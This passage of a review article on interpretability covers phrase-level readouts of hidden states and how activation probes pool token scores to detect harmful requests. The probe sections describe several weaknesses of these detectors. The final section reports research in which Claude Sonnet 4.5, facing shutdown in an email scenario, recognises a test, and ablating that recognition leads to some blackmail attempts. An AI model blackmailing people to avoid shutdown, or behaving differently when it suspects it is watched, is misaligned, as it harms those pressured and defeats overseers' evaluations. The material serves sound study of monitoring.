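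Gurnee and colleagues also measured how many sparse autoencoder features the J-lens reads clearly, by calculating how sharply each feature's J-lens scores concentrated on a few tokens. Even at the best layer, only about 15% of the features passed their threshold, not counting features that simply predict the next word. Most of the rest seemed to track syntax or formatting, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. They interpret these as low-level content that the model can't readily report. But describing such a feature also takes a phrase, so its token scores might be diffuse even if the model could report it.

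### How models assemble words from tokens

A phrase needs its own direction only if the model treats several tokens as one unit. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) provides some early evidence that models do this. The paper looks at words such as "northeastern", which a model may receive as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which refers to north or east.

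Feucht et al. (2024) trained linear probes on hidden states to recover the current token and the tokens before it. In Llama-2-7b, both became harder to recover around layer 10 at the last token of a name or a long word. They had expected the last token to keep a record of the earlier ones, so that the state at "Wars" would reveal "Star". They call this effect token erasure and suggest it is a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word. When they used the effect to search text for such units, they found plausible ones but missed many multi-token words.

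"Erasure" is a strong term, because hidden states almost always identify the full text, so the information about the pieces must still be there. It is only harder for a linear probe to read. This may still matter for a lexical readout, because its list at the end of a long word could lack both the pieces and the whole word.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) found that models also copy these units whole. Earlier research had identified induction heads, which are attention heads that copy text one token at a time. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. Feucht, Todd and colleagues looked for heads that copy entire words.

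The test used names such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A prompt contained a string of random tokens followed by the name, then the same random tokens followed by only "w". The researchers took the output of one attention head at the last random token, just before the second "w", and inserted it into a run where unrelated tokens replaced the first half of the prompt. An ordinary induction head would promote only "w" from that position. If "ax" also became more likely after "w", the head had probably carried information about more than the next token.

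They tested this with 1,024 names in four models and found concept induction heads mainly in the early to middle layers. These heads tended to attend to the last token of a name, where the model seems to store the meaning of the whole name. When random tokens replaced the name, the largest effects on the token after next were at least three times smaller, so the heads were not just copying any run of tokens.

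Feucht and colleagues tested what each kind of head does by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages. Without its concept induction heads, Llama-2-7b became worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy text. Without its token induction heads, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. When they disabled 32 token induction heads and asked models to copy passages exactly, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a shorter equivalent expression. The separation was weaker for single-token words, and disabling token induction heads in Pythia-6.9b gave less clear results.

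Gong and colleagues describe Entity Lens (Morand and colleagues, 2025) as a method that reconstructs an entity's multi-token name from the model's representation of that entity.

Most of this evidence concerns names the model has read. The black-hole prompt never includes the name, so the model has to infer it from a description. Phrase-level readouts are meant to handle this harder case.

### Template Lens and Oracle Lens

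A phrase-level readout needs a set of candidate phrases and a direction for each. Gurnee and colleagues proposed two ways to get them, and Gong and colleagues compared both with their own method.

Template Lens uses a fixed list. For each phrase $w$, Gong and colleagues generated 200 openings that the phrase would naturally complete, without using the phrase itself. They ran the model on each opening and averaged the hidden states at the last token to get $\mu(w)$. The phrase's direction is

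$$t(w) = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\big(\mu(w) - \mu\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all phrases, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the states and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The difference $\mu(w) - \mu$ captures what is special about states that lead up to the phrase. The inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which the states vary widely anyway.

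Template Lens can't find a phrase that isn't on its list. The original list had 12,800 phrases and included only 10.8% of the targets in Gong and colleagues' benchmark. For their comparison, Gong and colleagues tripled the list to 38,400 phrases, but it still included only 25.7% of the targets.

Oracle Lens writes its own phrases but needs several trained components. One network learns to turn the text of a phrase into a direction, and is used to build a large dictionary of phrase directions. The method then breaks real hidden states into combinations of these directions. The corresponding phrases serve as training answers for a language model, the oracle, which receives a hidden state and writes phrases that describe it. Further training rewards phrases from which the state can be rebuilt.

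Gong and colleagues extrapolate from trial runs that preparing Oracle Lens for one layer of Qwen3.6-27B would take 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100, a common data-centre chip. Template Lens took 20 to 30 hours for 52 layers, plus $1,500 to $2,000 in fees for outside models.

### How Concept Lens works

Their own method, Concept Lens, creates a new list of phrases for each prompt and uses the model under study to produce the directions. Once a J-lens exists, preparing the method for the same 52 layers takes at most about six minutes on one A100.

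The first stage proposes candidates at each layer, taking possible first tokens from the top 100 entries of the J-lens or R-lens list. For each first token, the method gives the model the original prompt, a line saying that a model reading that prompt will think of a concept, and the token itself, which the model then continues into a phrase. Candidates can have up to four tokens, and the method keeps at most 25 per layer.

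The second stage derives a vector for each candidate from a carrier prompt, which asks the model to remember the phrase and then continues with an unrelated sentence, "The capital of France is Paris." The method reads the hidden states on that sentence. Only the phrase changes from one carrier prompt to another, so differences between these states must come from the phrase. The vector is a weighted average of the differences:

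$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big)$$

Here $h_t(C)$ is the state at position $t$ of the unrelated sentence when the phrase is $C$, and $\mu_t$ is the average state at that position over 300 calibration words, each a single token with a known J-lens direction. The weights $\alpha_t$ add up to one and are larger at positions where the differences agree better with the known directions. Because the model reads the phrase in order, "black hole" and "hole black" can have different vectors.

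The carrier states come from one fixed layer, $c$. To read another layer, $\ell$, the method looks for a vector that has nearly the same effect there, as measured by the J-lens:

$$v_C^{(\ell)} = \arg\min_v\; \lVert J_\ell v - J_c v_C\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert v\rVert_2^2$$

The penalty on the length of $v$ prevents very large vectors when $J_\ell$ barely transmits some part of the effect. Finally, the method ranks candidates by how closely they match the hidden state:

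$$\text{score}(C) = \cos\big(\text{norm}(J_\ell v_C^{(\ell)}),\; \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

It scores ordinary tokens by the same rule, using their rows of the unembedding, so phrases and tokens compete in a single ranking.

To test whether the carrier produces the right vectors, Gong and colleagues chose 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models and fed each word to the carrier in two pieces, such as "air" and "port" for "airport". They then compared each resulting vector with the J-lens directions of all 500 words. The correct word was the closest match in 98.0 to 99.8% of cases. Averaging the two pieces' directions found the correct word in only 23 to 67% of cases, which confirms that adding tokens is a poor substitute for the carrier.

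A harder version of the test, run on three of the models with the R-lens, used the entire vocabulary as candidates. The correct token was in the top ten for at least 99.6% of words. This is convincing evidence that the carrier recognises a word from its pieces. But the test includes the word in the text, so it doesn't show that the method can find a concept that the text doesn't name.

### Results on 2,400 prompts

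For that harder task, Gong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to write 1,200 pairs of prompts. Each prompt describes a concept without naming it and asks for one of its properties, so a model should have to identify the concept before it can answer. The two prompts in a pair ask for the same property of different concepts. The concepts' names all take two to four tokens in every model. The name is a single word, such as "blackmail", in about 37% of prompts and a phrase in the rest.

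A readout succeeded if the target reached the top ten at any layer in a preset range, which covered 26 to 52 layers depending on the model. The table shows the percentage of the 2,400 prompts on which Concept Lens proposed the target and on which each readout succeeded.

| Model | Proposed (J-lens) | Top ten (J-lens) | Proposed (R-lens) | Top ten (R-lens) | Top ten (Template Lens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
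| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2 | 44.3 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.4 | 37.4 | 60.8 | 52.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.6 | 31.5 | 65.6 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.1 | 23.1 | 43.0 | 40.3 | 21.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.4 | 46.5 | 75.5 | 61.8 | 23.5 |
| Average | 43.5 | 36.6 | 61.7 | 54.5 | 21.7 |

A random ranking would have put the target in the top ten less than 0.1% of the time. The better version of Concept Lens still missed the target nearly half the time, even though a hit at any of dozens of layers counted as success. A researcher who reads only one layer would probably find the target less often.

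Most misses occurred because the method never proposed the phrase. When the researchers added the phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80.2 to 98.8% of cases with the J-lens and 81.8 to 95.9% with the R-lens. When they supplied the correct first token along with the prompt, the models completed the phrase correctly 89.9% of the time. The main difficulty is therefore finding the first token. If a concept is spread thinly over hundreds of tokens, they may all fall outside the top 100, and Concept Lens would have no useful token to start from.

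The advantage over Template Lens also comes mostly from having the right candidates. Dividing the averages shows that when a target was available, Template Lens and the J-lens version both placed it in the top ten about 84% of the time, and the R-lens version about 88%. When the researchers supplied every target, Template Lens reached 67.5 to 80.8%, below Concept Lens on every model. But this comparison favours Concept Lens, because its targets competed with at most 25 other phrases at each layer, while Template Lens's targets competed with 38,400.

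Small changes in wording had a large effect on some models. Gong and colleagues rewrote 1,518 of the prompts as questions or instructions and ran the J-lens version on three models. On Gemma-3-12B, it found 43 to 56% of the targets, depending on the format. On Qwen3-14B, it found at most about 4%, compared with 31.5% in the main test. They suggest that Qwen3-14B may not consistently form the intermediate concept when it reads these prompts. But the readout could equally have missed a concept that the model formed, and this result alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

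The same uncertainty affects the whole benchmark, since a model might reach an answer by association without identifying the concept. Lack of knowledge probably isn't the main problem, because in a control for a later experiment, the right answer stayed in the models' top ten in 90 to 97% of trials even after the researchers added a random vector.

### Guessing the phrase from the prompt

Concept Lens reads the prompt when it proposes phrases, and each prompt contains enough clues to identify the concept. A language model could suggest "black hole" from the description alone, so finding that phrase among the candidates would be weak evidence about the hidden state. Gong and colleagues ran several controls for this. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the target reached the top ten.

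| Model | With lens clues | Without lens clues | Fixed list, Concept Lens score | Fixed list, text probability | Own hidden state | Partner's hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9 | 41.3 | 98.3 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52.6 | 40.6 | 86.6 | 72.6 | 87.0 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.7 | 46.2 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.3 | 52.8 | 88.2 | 84.4 | 68.9 | 3.6 |
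| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.8 | 55.3 | 90.0 | 88.1 | 60.5 | 3.9 |

The first two columns of results compare the full R-lens version with one in which the model proposed phrases from the prompt alone, with no first token from the lens. The average fell only from 54.5% to 47.2%, and the result on Qwen3.6-27B improved. So the prompt is enough to produce most of the successful candidates, and the lens's first tokens can even make results worse.

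The next two columns cover prompts for which the model had proposed the target without being given a clue. The researchers ranked the same phrases either by how well they matched the hidden state or by the probability the model assigned them as text. Matching worked much better on the two smallest models, but its advantage on the other three was only 2 to 4 percentage points. Even that advantage may be overstated, because Concept Lens could use its best result from many layers, while text probability provided only one result. The hidden state therefore added little on the larger models to what the model could guess from the prompt.

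The last two columns show a more direct test of whether the score depends on the state. For 98 to 204 pairs per model, the researchers kept the phrases and their vectors fixed but replaced each prompt's hidden state with its partner's. The target then almost always dropped out of the top ten, so the score doesn't just measure how plausible a phrase sounds. But the two prompts also use different words. A state that reflected only the words "gravity" and "light" could favour "black hole" over the partner's concept, even if the model had not identified the object. Pairs of prompts with nearly the same words but different concepts would be a better test.

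The ranking was also less precise than you might infer from the top-ten figures. With the correct state, the target ranked first among the proposed phrases in only 5 to 13% of cases at the layer used.

Another control tested whether Concept Lens can distinguish concepts whose names begin with the same token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee". Gong and colleagues found 37 such pairs and counted a success only if each prompt favoured its own concept. Depending on the model, Concept Lens succeeded on 19 to 26 pairs, while guessing independently for each prompt would succeed on about 9. The phrase vectors therefore carry information from beyond the first token, but they failed to separate at least 11 pairs on every model.

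The paper's illustrations are open to the same objection about guessing, although one is harder to explain that way. In Llama-3.1-8B, "humour or irony" ranked third for a phrase the user meant sarcastically and 4,930th for the same phrase in a sincere context. Its rank therefore depended on the model's state, even if the candidate itself came from the text.

### Replacing one phrase with another

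If the model uses a phrase vector, replacing it should change the answer. Suppose one prompt describes New Zealand, another describes Costa Rica, and both ask for the capital. Replacing New Zealand's vector with Costa Rica's should change the answer from "Wellington" to "San José".

Gong and colleagues made such replacements at several layers. In simplified form, each edit was

$$\tilde h = h - \langle h, \hat v_C\rangle\,\hat v_C + \beta\,\hat v_D$$

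where $\hat v_C$ and $\hat v_D$ are the two phrases' vectors scaled to length one. The strength $\beta$ is how far the partner prompt's own state extends along $\hat v_D$, so the researchers did not tune it to get the desired answer. They removed the old concept at the last 12 positions and added the new one at as many final positions as its name has tokens.

Across the five models and both lenses, the partner's answer entered the top ten in 27.6 to 60.9% of trials. In 15.7 to 59.4% of trials, the original answer also dropped out, which the paper counts as a clean swap. Llama-3.3-70B gave the best results and Qwen3.6-27B the worst. Clean swaps occurred in only 1.4 to 9.8% of trials with Template Lens, and in 0.8 to 1.6% when random vectors of the same strength were added.

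Template Lens may do badly here because of its covariance correction. The correction helps to tell phrases apart, but it also turns the vector away from the direction in which the states differ. A vector that detects a phrase well may therefore not work well for writing that phrase into the model.

Compared with the rankings, these results are stronger evidence that the vectors represent the intended concepts. They show that the model can use a phrase vector once it is inserted, but the removal step is a better test of whether the model was already using one. Removing the original concept without adding another left the original answer in the top ten in only 30 to 43% of trials, which suggests that the model relied on the removed direction. However, the random control only tested adding vectors, so the study doesn't show how much damage removing an unrelated concept would do.

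### Free-text descriptions of hidden states

Some methods use a language model to describe a hidden state in free text, without a list of candidates. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, insert the state into a prompt for a description of what the state represents. They need little preparation and can produce any phrase, but the model will usually generate a fluent description whether or not the state supports it.

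According to the Concept Lens paper, *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Xilin Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that familiar word associations can override the information in the inserted state. The Concept Lens paper also cites related work by Lindsey (2026), in which models did not reliably detect concepts that a researcher had inserted into their states. Their success depended on the layer and the strength of the insertion.

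Natural language autoencoders add a check on the description. One network describes the hidden state in text, and a second is trained to reconstruct the state from that text alone. Training the two together rewards descriptions that preserve information about the state. This should discourage wholly invented descriptions, but a false detail could remain if it barely affects the reconstruction.

Gurnee and colleagues say that free-text methods can express phrases and relationships that the J-lens can't, but require more resources and carry more risk of invented content. One of their comparisons shows how hard it can be to tell whether the J-lens missed a concept or the free-text method invented it. A user wrote to Claude Opus 4.6 in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. A natural language autoencoder, which is a free-text method, indicated that the model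 represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no Russian-related tokens at those positions.

This counted as a failure of the J-lens in the comparison because the reference answers came from the earlier autoencoder study. But a hidden state depends only on the text up to its own position, so the model would have had to infer the nationality without any obvious clue. The model may have made that inference and the J-lens missed it, or the autoencoder result may be false. An independent probe or an intervention could help determine which explanation is right.

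Direct comparisons between phrase-level methods are rare. Gong and colleagues compared Concept Lens with a public version of Oracle Lens at layer 44 of Qwen3.6-27B, the only layer that version reads, and counted how often the target appeared anywhere in ten outputs. Concept Lens found 1.1% of the targets with the J-lens and 2.8% with the R-lens, and Oracle Lens found 2.2%. First tokens become readable in this model mainly at layers 50 to 60, so the test gives little indication of which method is better.

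## Detection studies where the evidence is spread over a text

Phrase-level readouts such as Concept Lens still describe one hidden state at a time. But whether a review is favourable or a letter is sarcastic can depend on a whole passage, so a researcher has to choose which positions to read and how to combine the results. Each position may hold too little evidence to stand out. Or the model may collect the evidence at a single position, which a researcher could easily overlook if the token there is a comma.

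### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues described such collection points in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older model families, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). They first looked for a direction that separates positive from negative adjectives. Five methods, including a linear probe and a difference of averages, gave similar directions in GPT-2 Small, with cosines between 0.73 and 0.99.

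They then examined which positions in short stories a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model relied on. In one story, John loves parties, Mark hates them, both receive an invitation to a gala, and the text ends with "John feels very". The model should give "excited" a higher probability than "nervous". Counting emotional words would not give the answer, because the story contains both "loves" and "hates".

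The researchers replaced the vectors that attention heads copy from chosen positions with those from a version of the story with the opposite preference. They froze the attention patterns so that the heads couldn't shift attention to other positions. Replacing the vectors for a whole phrase such as "John hates parties," reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 75%. Replacing only the comma had about as much effect (37%) as replacing only the words before it (38%).

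This reliance on punctuation increased with distance from the preferences. The full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases before them when no extra text followed the preferences, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens did.

Tigges and colleagues also tested real film reviews. They kept reviews that had at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy to 62%, and removing it only at commas lowered it to 82%. Random directions had almost no effect. In the abstract, they report the two losses as 76% and 36% because they count only the accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing. They conclude that nearly half of the direction's effect passes through commas. The share is smaller when measured by the gap between the model's scores for the two answers.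 That gap shrank by 71% when the direction was removed from every token and by 18% when it was removed only at commas, so commas account for about a quarter of the effect.

Replacing each comma's entire state with an average comma state hurt performance on this task about as much as removing only the sentiment direction at the commas. Most of what the commas contributed therefore seems to lie along that direction.

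In these experiments, changing the state at the comma changed the answer, which is evidence that the model stores sentiment there. A lexical readout could easily miss this sentiment, because the logit lens might list "and" or "but" at a comma whether the review is positive or negative. A researcher who labels a feature by the tokens that activate it might see commas and full stops and call it a punctuation feature. A detector that scores every position along the sentiment direction would do better, since a direction learned from adjectives also works at commas.

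### Ways to combine scores

Most detectors of this kind give each position $t$ a score $z_t = w \cdot h_t$, where $h_t$ is the hidden state and $w$ is a learned direction. They also need a pooling rule to turn the scores of all $T$ positions into one score for the text.

| Rule | Score for the text | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $z_T$ | The model has not gathered the evidence there |
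| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_t$ | A short relevant passage sits in a long text |
| Maximum | $\max_t z_t$ | The evidence is weak everywhere, or one word is misleading |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest average over any short window | The evidence extends well beyond one window |
| Learned attention | $\sum_t \alpha_t\,(v \cdot h_t)$ | The learned weights do not suit the new texts |

The attention weights come from a second learned direction, $q$:

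$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_t)}{\sum_s \exp(q \cdot h_s)}$$

If $q$ is zero, every position has the same weight and the rule reduces to the mean. If $q$ is a large multiple of $v$, nearly all the weight goes to the position with the highest score and the rule approximates the maximum. Learned attention can therefore behave like either rule, depending on its training texts.

In theory, the mean works better when many positions carry weak, fairly independent evidence, and the maximum works better when there is one strong signal. But the positions in a real text are not equivalent, and an average over a prompt includes states the model computed before the evidence appeared.

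### Comparisons on labelled texts

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* compared several rules using Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The table gives the results for text as F1 scores, which are high only if a detector finds most of the texts that contain the concept and raises few false alarms.

| Dataset | Last token | Mean | Embedding of the whole text | Asking the model | Maximum |
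|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (written arguments) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The maximum did best on all three text datasets and on three image datasets. The last token did no better than a randomly chosen one. However, the labels in these datasets mark the tokens that express a concept, and a text counts as positive if it contains any such passage, so the maximum should do well on them.

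The researchers tested the paper's claim about a few very high-scoring tokens by varying the threshold. Detection worked best when only the top 5 to 10% of the tokens labelled with the concept exceeded it. But this may be largely due to the detection rule, which flags a text if any token exceeds the threshold. If 2% of unrelated tokens exceeded it, independently of one another, a text of 100 unrelated tokens would have an 87% chance of a false alarm. The rule therefore needs a very high threshold even if the lower scores carry useful evidence. The poor results for the mean don't show whether the claim is true either, because the mean includes all the tokens outside the relevant passage.

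To explain the high scores, the researchers analysed a simplified attention head that both reads and writes along the concept's direction. If $s_i$ is token $i$'s score, the head changes it to

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \underset{j}{\text{softmax}}(\gamma\,s_i s_j)$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. A token with a high score gives more weight to other high-scoring tokens, so it gains more than a token with a low score. The researchers proved that each step widens the gap between any two unequal scores. The gaps at the top widen fastest when a few high scores already stand out. They found heads that partly fit this description for every concept they studied, and disabling those heads narrowed the gap between the top scores and the rest more than disabling random heads did.

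If this explanation is right, a token can score high because attention has copied evidence to it from other positions. The highest score then marks where the concept is easiest to detect, which may not be where the text expresses it. Unlike the comma experiments, the head experiments don't show which positions the model relies on, because they measured the effect on scores, not on answers.

Sparse autoencoder features were an exception. They detected concepts about equally well no matter what share of the tokens was counted, perhaps because their training already sets most activations to zero.

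*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared detectors of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The detectors differed mainly in their pooling rule. The maximum also beat the mean in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but by an average of only 1.5 to 2.1 AUC points. One wrong name can make an answer false, so the evidence is plausibly strong and local here too.

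McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found the opposite ranking for a property that depends more on context. They trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which the model's output could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The training texts were synthetic, and the six test sets came from other sources. The best rules for combining information across tokens were learned attention, the mean and weighting each token by its score, with only small differences between them. Using only the last token consistently worked badly. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means nearly matched the best rules on a set of medical texts, but not in general. They suggest that particular words are enough to recognise the stakes in medical texts, while other conversations require the whole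 context.

The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91 on the test sets. But with the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes conversations. The best language model tested as a classifier detected 55%.

The result also depends on which token positions researchers use to fit the direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used directions fitted to the state at the last token. Scoring every token along those directions and taking the maximum did worse in every case than scoring only the last token. According to the paper, this shows only that the directions don't transfer well to other positions. A direction fitted to all positions might have detected the concept there, but the study did not test one.

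### Very long inputs

The choice of pooling rule can matter much more in long texts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and on multi-turn conversations. The long benign prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code. To make the long harmful prompts, the team inserted a short request into similar material. In the harmful conversations, the purpose became clear only over several turns.

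The table gives error rates in percent.

| Pooling rule | Long benign prompts flagged | Long harmful prompts missed | Benign conversations flagged | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 99.1 | 8.2 | 63.3 |
| Learned attention | 0.0 | 87.9 | 3.3 | 35.9 |
| Learned attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 29.3 |
| Maximum of a moving average | 13.6 | 1.7 | 75.4 | 5.4 |
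| Trained with attention, tested with maxima | 44.0 | 0.0 | 70.5 | 2.7 |
| Maximum of attention averages over 10 tokens | 1.2 | 3.0 | 11.5 | 26.3 |

The mean missed almost every harmful request in a long prompt because the surrounding code diluted it. Learned attention had nearly the same problem. Suppose it gives a relevant token 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the relevant token then gets 75% of the total weight, but among 900,000 tokens it gets only 0.3%. (The paper at one point describes attention's weakness on long texts as too many false alarms, but these results show missed requests instead.)

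The maximum, by contrast, produces more false positives as texts get longer. If one ordinary token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold by chance, and tokens vary independently, at least one token will exceed it in about 1% of benign texts with 1,000 tokens and in nearly all benign texts with 900,000. Kramár and colleagues used the rule in the last row for most of their further tests. It averages over short windows, which limits the dilution and gives a single odd token less influence than it has on a plain maximum.

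On long prompts, the mean missed requests that other rules found in the same model's states, so the detector missed a concept that was present there. Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced its miss rate from 88% to about 1%, at 22 times the training cost. The thresholds may partly explain the misses, since the team set them on short texts. Even the mean might score long harmful prompts slightly higher than equally long benign ones, in which case a threshold adjusted for length could help tell them apart.

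The conversations are closer to having weak evidence at many positions, but the plain mean did badly on them too. The rules that missed few harmful conversations flagged most of the benign ones. The test was difficult even for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the conversations from their text. It flagged 20% of the benign conversations and missed 14% of the harmful ones.

### Averaging over generated text

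The tokens a model writes can also hold evidence about what it has read. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 captions of Wikipedia images and asked it to imagine each scene. They recorded the last-layer state vectors at 128 generated tokens and combined them directly, without using a concept score.

The test, which had no concept labels, measured whether captions of similar pictures produced similar vectors, using a vision model to compare the pictures. On this measure, called alignment, perfect agreement scores 1 and unrelated data score about 0. The mean of the generated tokens scored 0.41, the maximum 0.35 and attention pooling 0.29, about the same as the best single token. The mean of the prompt tokens scored only 0.18, no better than the best individual tokens near the end of the prompt.

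Wang and colleagues conclude that different generated tokens hold complementary information. To check for a statistical artefact, they added random noise to the averages. This lowered the alignment when captions were paired with the right pictures, but not when they were paired at random, so averaging is unlikely to raise alignment between unrelated data. But averaging would also help if every token held the same information with different noise, because the noise would cancel out. The control doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

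One of their experiments produced an effect like the one at commas. They made the model begin its response with "Let me recall what I know", and alignment rose sharply at these words, before the response had described the scene. The phrase was the same for every caption, so the differences between the states must have come from the captions. A list of the tokens with the most informative states would show only a stock phrase. The result shows where information about the scene becomes detectable, but not whether the model later uses it from those positions.

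### Topic words

A detector that combines scores over a passage may be responding only to topic words. McKenzie and colleagues wrote examples to challenge their attention probe, including one in which someone asked if it was wrong to have collected a food delivery through the emergency exit. The probe classified the message as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". They had already used a word-counting classifier to remove training texts that depended too much on giveaway words, but this did not fully solve the problem.

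He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied false alarms on harmless expert discussions that share technical terms with harmful requests. They blamed rules that let a few high-scoring tokens decide the result. Their alternative first averages the scores over every window of 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

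The new rule averages the eight highest window scores. In one technical field, this improved results by 1.2 to 2.1 points on three models, measured by a version of AUC that emphasises low false-alarm rates. The gain on Llama-3.1-8B was 2.0 points, but the new rule's results on that model had a standard deviation of 2.8 between runs.

He, Sel and colleagues say the rule effectively requires several windows to support a decision. But the windows overlap, so one token with a very high score raises 16 consecutive windows and can fill all eight places. The researchers also added a training penalty for uneven scores. The penalty brought a further gain of 0.5 to 0.7 points when they applied it only to benign texts. The gain disappeared when they applied it to harmful texts too, perhaps because real evidence often occurs in several separate places. Even with these changes, the detector did worse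 on long professional conversations full of technical terms.

Testing a detector on benign texts that resemble harmful ones gives some idea of how much it depends on vocabulary. The rule that Kramár and colleagues chose flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, and 91% of short harmful requests. The subject alone did raise some false alarms. The cybersecurity questions and the harmful requests did not have identical vocabularies, but topic words can't easily explain such a large difference between their rates.

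Another approach keeps the subject constant and varies only the style. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, had a model answer the same questions in different tones. They ran the answers through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest activation of each of 65,536 sparse autoencoder features in each answer. They looked for features that were active in more answers with one tone than with the others.

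The top feature for a casual tone had a label about slang and informal speech. The top feature for an organised tone was labelled as transitions between questions and answers in educational texts, and the one for an imaginative tone as groups gathering to share stories. GPT-5 rated how well the labels of the top five features matched the intended tone, and the average was 0.8 out of 1. Features pooled by the maximum can therefore pick up differences in style when the questions are the same. But some of the labels describe a local sign of the style instead of the style itself, so an auditor who searched for "imaginative" could miss the storytelling feature.

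Wang and colleagues came closer to holding the vocabulary fixed by shuffling the words in each generated response and running the shuffled text through the model again. Alignment fell but stayed above chance, so the words alone account for part of the effect. The fall is harder to interpret, because shuffling also turns normal text into nonsense. A stricter test would use pairs of normal texts with the same words and opposite labels. For example, a detector of John's attitude to parties should distinguish "John loves parties and Mark hates them" from "Mark loves parties and John hates them".

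## Audits of large models with word-list readouts

Detectors of harmful requests and emotions need labelled examples of their target, which an auditor looking for unknown problems in a new model may not have. A word list needs no examples, so it can reveal a concept that nobody thought to search for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports how Anthropic's researchers used the J-lens in this way on Claude models. It also documents several concepts that the models used but that did not appear in the lists.

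### Signs that a model recognises a test

The best-supported finding comes from a scenario that gives a model a reason to blackmail someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens readout included "fake" and "fictional", along with "leverage" at the emails about the affair and "survival" at the shutdown notice.

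To find out whether the model's suspicion affected its behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 tokens, such as "fictional", "scenario" and "benchmark", at every position in the layers where the lens gives readable lists. They compared 180 responses with the ablation and 180 without it, from six versions of the prompt. With the ablation, the share of responses in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 (7%). The model still refused in most responses with the ablation, usually on ethical grounds.

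The outside reviewer who reproduced the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B raised a simpler explanation. Removing the direction for "scenario" makes the model less likely to write the word, and a model that hasn't written down its suspicion may reason differently from then on. The original responses allow a partial check, because in about 52 of them the model didn't mention a test, and it didn't attempt blackmail in any of those either. If not mentioning a test were enough to cause blackmail 7% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 52 responses would be only about 2%. The ablation therefore probably did more than stop the model from writing down its suspicion. But the responses came from six prompts, and Gurnee and colleagues report no control that removed the directions for unrelated words, so some of the change could come from disturbing the model in general.

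A sparse autoencoder feature gives some independent support. The texts that activated it most covered subjects such as neutron capture and a conference on graph algorithms. A researcher who saw only those texts might have labelled the feature "technical writing", but its J-lens list contained "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". When the team suppressed the feature in the blackmail scenario, the model called the situation a test in 10 of 50 responses, down from 28.

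They also used the lens to score a model's suspicion that it is being tested. The score is the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the lens, minus the average for 100 unrelated words. When they rewrote 11 sets of test prompts to look more like real use, the score fell on all 11, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. However, six of 16 evaluations scored no higher than ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

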